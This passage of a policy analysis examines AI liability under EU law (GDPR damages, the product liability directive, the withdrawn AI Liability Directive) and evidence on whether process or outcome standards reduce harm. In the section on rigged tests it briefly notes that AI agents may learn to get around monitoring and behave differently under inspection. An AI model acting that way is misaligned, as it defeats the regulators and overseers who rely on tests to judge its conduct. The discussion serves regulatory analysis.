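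The Court of Justice disagreed with much of that reasoning in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), whose text BAILII, a free database of judgments, publishes:

- A leak does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk and does not expect them to eliminate it.
- The agency, not the claimant, has to prove that its safeguards were adequate.
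- The national court must examine what the safeguards were, how the agency applied them and what effect they had in practice. It cannot stop at the agency's intentions or automatically accept an expert's report.
- The agency does not escape liability merely because hackers caused the leak.
- Fear of future misuse can count as damage if the court finds it well founded.

The GDPR's security duty works like a reasonableness standard, except that the data controller has to prove it met the standard. A Bulgarian judge's review is also more demanding than the ICO's review of Snap's DPIA, which did not endorse the company's reasoning, because the judge has to ask whether the safeguards worked.

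A week later the Court ruled on fault in case C-667/21, *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, which concerned a health insurance review board that had assessed one of its own employees. According to *Article 82 GDPR* (2024), a summary by the law firm Houthoff, liability requires fault, but courts presume fault until the organisation proves it was not at fault, and the degree of fault does not change the amount owed.

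*One, Two, Three… Fault?* (Buzzoni 2024) points out that the two rulings fit together poorly. In the Bulgarian case, the Court required the agency to prove that no breach of its duties had caused the damage. Under the later ruling, an organisation can apparently also escape liability by proving that it broke the rules without intent or negligence. The difference matters for AI because a program can process data unlawfully through a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. An employer using such a program would owe compensation under the first approach but not under the second.

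The Court has since kept the presumption of fault and made it hard to rebut. In case C-741/21 (also on BAILII), the German legal database company juris kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, and blamed an employee who had ignored instructions. The Court held that a company must make sure its staff follow its instructions, so giving them is not a defence. The same applies to an employer whose policy tells recruiters to check the CV program's rejections if the recruiters never do so.

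Two later rulings are relevant to job applicants. The first, from September 2025, concerned a bank employee who had revealed a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone the applicant knew. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that negative feelings can be enough for compensation. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), an optician had refused to tell a newsletter subscriber what data it held on him. The Court held that such a refusal can itself entitle a person to compensation, including for uncertainty about whether a company is processing their data. But a person who hands over data to manufacture a claim gets no compensation, because he caused his own loss.

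### The rejected applicant's claim

Suppose the applicant who had been ill asks the employer for her data and learns that the CV program rejected her without anyone reading her application. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. Suppose also that no exception applies and that the employer never wrote a DPIA. Her claim would run as follows:

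| What the court asks | The answer in her case |
|---|---|
| Did the employer break the GDPR? | Yes, by automating the decision and by skipping the DPIA |
| Did she suffer damage? | Distress counts, however slight, if she proves it, and so can a financial loss |
| Did a breach cause the damage? | She has to prove this |
| Was the employer at fault? | The court presumes so unless the employer proves otherwise |
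| How much does it owe? | National rules decide, with no punitive element |

Causation is the hardest step. To link her rejection to the missing DPIA, she would have to argue that a proper assessment would have exposed the penalty for employment gaps and that the employer would then have removed it. The automated decision is a better basis for her claim, since a person reading her CV might have put her through.

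Even then, she lost only a chance at the job. Suppose she would have been one of five equally strong candidates for a job paying 10,000 euros more than she now earns. A court that compensates lost chances proportionately might award 2,000 euros for the first year. A court that requires her to show she would probably have got the job would award nothing for the lost chance, so she could claim only for her distress. The further a breach lies from the decision, the less compensation it is likely to bring the person harmed, so regulators will mostly be left to deal with paperwork failures.

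German credit-scoring cases test whether the company that produces a score can be liable when another company makes the decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth) held that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if a lender's choice depends decisively on it. The court presumed such dependence, subject to rebuttal, where the lender pays for the scores. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that one first-instance court awarded a claimant 3,000 euros for several breaches. The credit agency Schufa announced appeals, and higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich have rejected the view that its scores count as automated decisions. The Bayreuth court's reasoning could also apply to the provider of a hiring program whose customers follow its rankings.

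If the employer had complied with every GDPR duty and the program had still misjudged her, Article 82 would give her nothing.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 product liability directive still governs earlier products.

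The new directive defines software as a product. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) states that this includes AI systems and software that customers use online, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

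Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was still within their control. A provider that can update its AI system remotely therefore remains liable for defects the system develops after the sale.

Another defence makes the liability less strict. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in its control. AI developers may rely on this defence often, because new kinds of failure keep appearing. But the standard is objective, so a developer cannot use the defence to excuse failing to run a test that it could have run. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of product where the public interest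 justifies this.

When several companies are liable under the directive, an injured person can claim the full loss from any solvent one, and no contract can limit the claim. Colorado law instead divides the loss among the companies by fault.

### AI Act documents in court

The directive makes the documentation required by the AI Act useful to people who sue over an injury. For example, a patient might sue the provider of a hospital's scan-reading program if it reported that her scan was clear and doctors found a tumour eight months later.

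She must first show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with the scan and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible. The court must then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The obvious evidence to request is the technical documentation from the AI Act's conformity assessment, which includes test results and accuracy for specific groups. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years, which is also the normal time limit for bringing a product liability claim.

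Suppose the documentation shows that the program missed 5% of tumours in testing, but only 20 of the tumours came from patients under 40, and it missed nine of those. The court might find that the test data did not represent younger patients well enough, which would breach the AI Act. The directive presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. In its article on AI liability, the legal publisher Chambers counts the AI Act among the sources of such requirements.

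The court would also presume that the defect caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage, as when a missed tumour leads to a late diagnosis. The provider can rebut both presumptions, for example by proving that treatment eight months earlier would have made no difference.

If the provider withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the claimants could not see the vendor's bias tests and gained nothing from the refusal. The directive's articles require courts to consider confidentiality but do not mention lawyers' privilege, so European companies may also try claiming privilege under national law. If a claimant still faces excessive technical difficulty in proving her case after disclosure, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

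A breach helps the patient more than compliance helps the provider. With a complete file, the provider would avoid the presumption of defect that applies when safety rules are broken, but the patient could still argue that nobody expects a scan reader to miss nearly half the tumours in younger patients. A provider can use compliance as a defence only if the law required the defective feature.

Providers have an incentive not to test, because recorded bad results are evidence against them and hiding those results triggers the presumption. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the provider has, so a provider that never tested its program on younger patients has no results to disclose. The AI Act should close this gap by making the missing test a breach, but its duties for AI in medical devices start 20 months after the new liability rules. Until then, claimants will have to rely on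 existing safety law for medical devices. Because the Act exempts older systems, claimants may never be able to use it against some products.

### Who and what the directive leaves out

The hospital is usually not liable under the directive, because it only used the program. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it sells a system under its own name, develops one for its own use, or substantially modifies one without the original manufacturer's consent and then puts it into service. A private clinic that retrained the scan reader to look for a different disease could count as a manufacturer. Ignoring the provider's instructions would not make a clinic a manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue it under national negligence law. If the clinic's mistake and the program's defect both contributed to the harm, the provider still owes her full compensation.

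The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. It compensates financial losses that follow from such damage, such as the patient's lost wages, but not a financial loss on its own. Discrimination is not on the list either. The two laws therefore cover quite different cases:

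| What happened | GDPR, Article 82 | Product liability directive |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring program wrongly rejected an applicant | Yes, if a GDPR breach caused the loss | No |
| A fraud model cost a family its childcare benefit | Yes, if a GDPR breach caused the loss | No |
| Shop staff accused a shopper after a false facial match | Yes, including distress, if a GDPR breach caused it | Only for an injury or a recognised psychological illness |
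| A scan reader missed a tumour | Only if a GDPR breach caused it | Yes, if the program was defective |

The documents that the AI Act requires cannot help anyone claim compensation under the directive for most of the harms that the Act's list of high-risk uses concerns, such as unfair decisions about jobs, credit and benefits.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with its draft of the product liability rules. The proposal would have left each country's fault-based liability law in place and changed how claimants prove their cases. It covered both providers and deployers, and any kind of damage that national law compensates, which could include discrimination and financial loss.

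Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The proposal's second presumption concerned causation. A court would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if three things held:

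- the defendant had breached a duty meant to protect against the damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output;
- the claimant had shown that the output led to her damage.

If the CV program's instructions had required the employer to review a sample of rejected CVs every month, and the employer had never done so, the applicant could have used that failure to establish fault. The court would then have presumed that the failure led to her rejection, unless the employer proved that the reviews would have changed nothing. She would still have needed a national law that compensates people for losing a chance of a job.

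The presumption would have helped claimants most where evidence was missing. If the employer could show from its logs that the reviews would have changed the outcome for only 30 of 100 applicants like her, it might have rebutted the presumption in all 100 cases, because in each one the failure probably made no difference.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to Chambers, the formal withdrawal came in the second half of the year, during a rethink of over-regulation that followed the United States' turn towards deregulation. Chambers describes this as an inversion of the EU's original approach, since in 2017 the European Parliament had started with civil liability for autonomous robots.

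There were reasonable arguments for withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive. The new product liability directive already contained similar rules for the most serious physical harms. The proposal would still have left companies facing 27 national liability laws rather than one uniform rule. Its presumptions also depended heavily on breaches of AI Act duties that did not yet apply, and legislators could wait to see whether claimants struggled without the presumptions.

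The argument against withdrawing the proposal is that it was aimed at cases the other laws miss. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, opposed the withdrawal. Without common rules, national courts may each ease the burden of proof in their own way, so companies could face more variation than under the proposal. The rejected applicant also has the greatest need for a presumption of causation, because Article 82 of the GDPR leaves her to prove causation herself.

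EU discrimination law fills part of the gap. Once a rejected job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But the applicant has to obtain those facts first. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that rejected applicants have no right to be told whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count as evidence of discrimination. For people treated unfairly by software, losing the right to demand evidence in the proposed AI Liability Directive was probably worse than losing its presumptions.

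### Liability as the main instrument

Some scholars think the EU should have relied on liability from the start. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) criticised the AI Act while its text was still under negotiation. The Act works backwards from possible harms to the measures that might prevent them, an approach they think suits lifts better than a technology with as many uses as AI.

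They objected especially to two of its requirements. The draft required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, but a developer can judge this only by comparing the data with the truth, which it often does not know and which changes over time. The draft also required human oversight, but people cannot check every output, a sample will usually miss rare failures, and a supervisor may react too late or judge the system less accurately than the system judges the case. The legislators later softened the data requirement to "sufficiently" representative, which weakens the first objection somewhat, but the objection to human oversight still applies.

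Kretschmer and colleagues would instead attach sanctions to harmful results, so that companies have to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it. Who pays would depend on how the system runs and where the problem with its data comes from:

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System that is continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the companies' and users' control, such as a change in the world | Developer | Developer |
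| Strategic behaviour, such as people gaming the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

One example of a system deployed once is a car park system that reads number plates. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update, but if a driver uses a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. The developer and operator of a chatbot that learns from its users should be jointly liable, because neither can fix a manipulated model alone.

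For continually updated systems, one proposal would replace the AI Act's high-risk rules with a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which developers could not pass on to customers by contract. It would still ban some uses outright. Developers could escape liability only by disclosing enough about their inputs, so even this proposal depends on some documentation.

A duty to correct unlawful results is much simpler than the AI Act, and it would stop a provider from using its terms of sale to leave an employer responsible for a flaw the employer cannot fix. But it works only if someone notices the unlawful result. A driver stuck at the barrier would notice, but a rejected applicant probably would not.

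Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give the economic argument for liability in a theoretical model, which they have not tested on data. A provider chooses how open its system is to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers require a minimum of openness, so the provider meets the minimum and stops there. It then reduces harm only as far as penalties make this worthwhile, and penalties depend on evidence that the provider partly controls. In simplified form, the provider's effort to reduce harm is

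$$e = \frac{E + L}{k}$$

where $E$ is the expected penalty that depends on such evidence, $L$ is the expected liability for harm itself, and $k$ is how quickly the cost of reducing harm rises. A provider can shrink $E$ by being hard to audit, but it cannot shrink $L$ in that way.

In the numerical example, $k$ is 1 and harm would occur with a probability of 0.6 if the provider did nothing. The best effort for society is 0.6, which reduces that probability to zero. A provider whose customers find it hard to switch, and whom no independent auditor checks, chooses an effort of 0.23, which leaves a 0.37 probability of harm. Making it easier to switch raises the effort to 0.33, and adding strong independent audits raises it to 0.6. Liability alone could also raise it to 0.6 if the provider expected to pay for about 42% of the harm it caused.

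That share is realistic for injuries, where victims know what happened and the new directive gives them access to the file. In the hiring example under Article 82, the share was 5%, because one victim in 20 won compensation. For hidden harms, companies also hold most of the evidence a claimant needs, so $L$ shrinks for the same reason as $E$.

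## Evidence on whether each kind of standard reduces harm

In the 1990s, US lawmakers began requiring firms to plan how to prevent pollution and food contamination, and researchers have since compared firms that had this duty with firms that did not. AI laws are too new for such comparisons, so most of the evidence on process standards comes from factories and food plants. The best evidence on outcome standards comes from river pollution and road crashes.

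### Planning laws for chemicals and juice

Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, including the Massachusetts law that requires firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the differences between states to test these laws, following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of chemical releases that plants report. Plants under a planning law reduced their releases more than other plants did, and they were more likely to have cut pollution at its source. The extra fall in releases was about 30%, but it lasted only for roughly the first six years of a law.

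*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* gives a smaller estimate: state pollution-prevention programmes cut average releases by about 12%. Releases fell by 24% in states that adopted the programmes early and by 5% in states that adopted them late. The early states were probably the keenest to make their programmes work. If so, a reluctant government that copies another's AI law should expect a smaller effect.

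Both studies measure chemicals by the pound, so a mild solvent counts as much as the same weight of a carcinogen. The plants also report the figures themselves. A version of the second study notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check what plants report.

The evidence on food measures harm more directly. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice processors to adopt the kind of hazard planning that meat plants already used. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, analysed illness data for 1998 to 2008 with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in illnesses from products under a rule with the change from products outside it. They estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits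 compare favourably with its cost.

Planning alone may not explain the result. The FDA's (1998) proposed juice rule also required a "5-log reduction", meaning that processing must cut harmful germs by a factor of 100,000. This is a performance standard that an inspector can test for. The study therefore supports a plan tied to a measurable result, which is more than most AI laws require.

Results for looser schemes are mixed. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes a survey of 3,200 manufacturing sites, some of which had adopted formal environmental management because customers demanded it. Those sites reported more progress than others on energy use, recycling and spills, but no difference on anything else, and each site was rating itself. Another study looked at a voluntary programme for metal finishers that began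 in 1998. More than 300 firms joined and could show reductions since 1992, but many of those reductions came before the programme began.

Firms that are already improving tend to join voluntary schemes, which makes the schemes look effective. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that joining a federal programme to reduce toxic releases was not associated with the fall in releases. The same selection problem affects New York's published hiring audits.

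Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based rules can work but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection. Some participants at the conference they report on doubted that planning alone would ever lead a firm to make a large investment. This suggests that an employer required to write a plan for its AI hiring program might remove a penalty for employment gaps, which costs little, but would be less likely to replace a program it has just bought.

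### Limits backed by fines

US paper mills have permits that limit how much waste they can discharge into rivers, which makes them a good test of performance standards. The economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied what happened after regulators fined a mill. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's research directory, *Compliance Literature Search Results* (2007). Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined one. Enforcement without a fine had little effect, and the effect of a fine weakened considerably after a year.

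Total discharges in a state fell by about 7% in the year after a fine, mostly because mills went further below their limits than the law required. Shimshack and Ward (2008) stress that most mills in the industry already complied.

If employers respond to fines as paper mills do, a few well-publicised fines could do more to improve compliance with an AI law than extensive guidance, provided the regulator keeps imposing them. But both a mill and its regulator can measure the mill's discharge, so other mills know what they have to change. An employer that hears of a fine for an inadequate impact assessment may write a longer assessment without making its use of AI any safer.

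### When judges accept the paperwork

Lauren Edelman's research on job discrimination law, which Selbst drew on in criticising impact assessments, suggests how a process standard can weaken the outcome standard beside it. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call the mechanism "legal endogeneity" in *When organizations rule* (2011), meaning that the organisations a law regulates come to shape what it requires. Managers begin to treat grievance procedures and similar policies as signs of compliance, and courts later do the same.

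In a later paper from the same project, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the existence of a policy without examining whether it worked.

That does not prove that the policies caused the wins. A judge who already thinks the employer should win may mention its policy as one more reason. Employers with policies may also discriminate less, in which case some of the deference was deserved. The researchers could not check what had happened at work beyond what judges wrote, and most disputes never produce a judicial opinion.

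The law professor Ari Waldman describes a similar shift in privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). His interviews and other research suggest that companies have handed much of their privacy work to compliance staff and outside vendors, who turn broad duties into checklists, templates and records. This is good evidence of how paperwork comes to replace the aim of protecting privacy, but it cannot show how common this is or whether people fare worse at companies that rely on checklists.

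Courts and regulators do not always defer to an organization's own assessments. The judges in *Bridges* examined what South Wales Police had actually found out about bias, and the UK regulator read Snap's assessments closely enough to provisionally reject four of them. The wording of a law also matters. Edelman's findings are a stronger objection to the presumption in Colorado's repealed act than to California's rules, because the presumption would have instructed all judges to defer, as some already do by habit, while California's rules leave courts to weigh a firm's testing.

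### How much experience an outcome test needs

An outcome standard avoids these problems only if there are enough outcomes to judge. Suppose a system has run $n$ times without causing a certain harm, and each run carries the same independent chance $p$ of causing it. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, solves

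$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the risk is probably below 3%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate.

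Mileage has grown faster than those figures made likely. Waymo, which has logged the most driverless miles of any company in the United States, had covered about 127 million by the end of September 2025, and its fleet has grown since. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. People had died in crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car, and the result depends on whether those deaths are counted.

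Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can detect a difference in injury rates after fewer miles. Waymo's researchers found that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The estimate had a wide uncertainty interval, and the company was assessing its own cars, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance or bias alone. Concluding that the cars also kill fewer people requires assuming that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. That assumption is reasonable, though a rare software fault could make it false.

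The same arithmetic gives the experience needed for other limits:

| What a clean record should show | Experience needed |
|---|---|
| A hiring program rejects no more than 5% of qualified applicants | About 60 qualified applicants |
| A face recognition system wrongly flags no more than one person in 1,000 | 3,000 passers-by |
| A chatbot seriously harms no more than one user in a million | 3 million users |
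| A car causes no more deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles |

To test the program on people who had long illnesses, the employer needs 60 qualified applicants with that history. If it gets five a year, that will take 12 years. A provider that pools the records of 50 such employers would have enough in about three months, which is a strong reason to give providers the duty to monitor results.

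The rule of three also assumes that every run resembles the next. A software update can make past performance a poor predictor of future performance, and one flaw can harm thousands of people at once. Reed and colleagues add that generative AI may respond differently to the same request, so a regulator can learn little from a single failure about whether the system will fail that way again.

Regulators cannot wait for results when they are trying to prevent the rarest and worst events. Coglianese points out in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* that loss of life in a disaster is a poor measure of a firm's performance because it is what the regulator wants to avoid. In a study that Coglianese and Nash describe, more than 15,000 chemical plants had nearly 2,000 accidents in total, so at least 13,000 plants had none. Those clean records could not distinguish careful plants from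 lucky ones. Process standards are therefore sometimes the only standards available before a disaster, even though the evidence for them is weak.

### Rigged tests and silent harms

A limit on results can also fail when the firm learns how the regulator measures them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and then switched on the full pollution controls. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

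The limit was sound, but the regulator tested the cars in conditions that the manufacturer could recognise. If an authority always sends hiring programs the same 400 graded CVs, providers could likewise tune their programs to that set without improving them for other applicants. Testing on live applications, chosen without warning, would be harder to prepare for. Reed and colleagues describe a further risk with AI agents, whose training may encourage them to find ways around monitoring. An agent could then perform differently under inspection even if no one at the company planned it.

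Outcome tests also miss harms that nobody reports. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed one. Those patients had physical injuries and knew which hospital had treated them. Coglianese notes that victims of food poisoning often cannot trace it to a particular plant, because the food may have spoiled later in a shop or kitchen. A rejected job applicant usually has even less information about what caused the harm.

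Two complaints in two years about New York's hiring tools could occur with almost any amount of discrimination. The driverless-car figures are much more informative, partly because the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes since 2021.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Monitoring finds harm that victims miss, but it also creates evidence against the firm that does it. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly plead ignorance, while a firm that monitors closely loses that excuse and may have to intervene. The problem is worst when the firm learns of the harm too late to prevent it but early enough to be held responsible. This is a legal argument, and they do not measure how many firms monitor less because of it. The incentive to monitor less is nevertheless easy to reproduce with plausible numbers.

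Suppose a hiring program has run for a year, and there is a one-in-five chance that it has a serious fault. If it does, the employer owes its victims $200,000 for each year of use. A test costs $10,000 and a repair $30,000. Without a test, the victims have a 10% chance of finding out and winning. With a failed test on file, their chance of winning for the past year rises to 50%. The employer's expected costs over the past year and the next are:

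| Choice | Expected cost to the employer |
|---|---|
| Do not test | $8,000 |
| Test, repair any fault, and let claimants see the results | $36,000 |
| Test, repair any fault, and keep the results from claimants | $20,000 |

Society benefits from the test, because testing and repair cost $16,000 on average and prevent $40,000 of harm in the coming year. The employer still does better by not testing, even if the law keeps the results from claimants, because victims so rarely win. If there is a fault, withholding the results also cuts the victims' expected compensation for the first year from $100,000 to $20,000.

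A duty to test makes testing worthwhile for the employer only if the expected fine for not testing exceeds $28,000 when claimants can see the results, or $12,000 when they cannot. With a 5% chance of inspection, the fines themselves would have to exceed $560,000 and $240,000. New York's maximum fine for a full year without an audit is just under $550,000. If inspectors actually caught 5% of offenders, that would be enough when claimants cannot see the results and almost enough when they can.

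### Credit, protection and compulsory reports

Some regulators offer credit for testing and candour. The ICO promises to take self-reporting into account, and Texas gives firms a defence if they find their own violations. Such credit helps a firm with the regulator but does not protect it from private claims, which in the example account for most of the cost of knowing about a violation. A firm that earns credit merely for having an audit also has reason to commission an easy one, as New York's audit with randomly generated scores illustrates. Credit is safer when it depends on what the firm fixed after an unfavourable result.

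Protected disclosure also limits what others can do with a report. Coglianese and Crum point to aviation, where the US regulator lets people anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots. They suggest a compulsory central reporting system for AI incidents, building on a voluntary repository that a private organisation already maintains. Regulators and firms could then see whether separate incidents share a technical cause.

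Anonymous reports suit that purpose because a regulator looking for a pattern does not need to know whom to blame, but they do not help the person who was harmed. One compromise would protect a firm's own analysis but give claimants access to the raw records so they could run their own tests. The ruling on Workday's bias tests took roughly this approach, but the raw records belonged to hundreds of separate employers, which shows how difficult the compromise is in practice.

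In Burnat and Davidson's model, compulsory incident reporting adds a source of evidence that a provider cannot cut off by making its system hard to audit. The strength of reporting depends on the share of incidents that reach the regulator multiplied by the size of the sanction. In their example, if the penalty equalled the harm, full prevention would require reports on about 42% of harms, the same share as for liability.

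That share is realistic for car crashes, which leave wreckage and police records. It is optimistic for unfair rejections, because a duty to report what a firm knows gives it another reason not to look for them. Colorado's 2024 act dealt with this by pairing the report with a yearly review for discrimination. The EU's AI Act also combines incident reports with monitoring after sale, but the provider decides what data to collect. It could therefore follow its plan for years without comparing how the program treats people with long illnesses and how it treats others.

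### Studies of AI rules themselves

Research on AI rules has so far mostly measured compliance. The New York studies counted missing audits and flawed ratios but did not compare applicants' chances before and after the law. A 2025 study cited by Burnat and Davidson examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House, and found widespread partial compliance and reports that resembled marketing. Burnat and Davidson propose ways to test their own model on real data.

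Researchers could soon use the method that Bennear applied to chemical plants, because AI rules start at different times in different places. Colorado's notices begin in January 2027, Connecticut's in October 2027, and the EU's duties for hiring tools in December 2027. A vendor that sells the same program in all three could compare the change in results after each date with the change in places without a new rule.

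Hiring offers far more data than fatal crashes do. Suppose a law raised a hiring program's selection rate for older applicants from 18% to 19%. Researchers would need about 24,000 older applicants before the law and 24,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A large vendor can process that many in weeks. Researchers would need more applicants to rule out changes in the job market as the cause, and a comparison group of younger applicants to tell whether the gap had narrowed.

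Researchers lack access to the data they need to measure whether these standards reduce harm. Neither Colorado's new act nor the EU's rules require firms to publish selection rates by group, and New York's published ratios come from different tools, employers and periods, so they are hard to compare. Unless vendors or their customers share the underlying records, researchers will be able to count the notices employers send but not how many applicants get a fairer result.
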